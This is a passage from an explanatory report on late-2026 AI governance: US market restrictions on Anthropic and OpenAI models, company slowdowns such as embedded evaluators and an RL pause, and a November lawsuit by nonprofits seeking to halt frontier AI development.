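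However, the US government had shown that it could act without a new law. In June, three months before the thread, it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. Those actions affected who could use the models, while Coxon's ban would restrict the work of improving them, which a company can continue while its products are off sale.

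Company conduct had changed more than the law, though mostly at Anthropic. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and introduced its 14-day wait and six-week delay. Amodei wrote that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. OpenAI's main slowdown was its pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack, which began in August and so was not a response to Coxon. No frontier lab had stopped improving its models.

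On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). They want the court to stop further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity.
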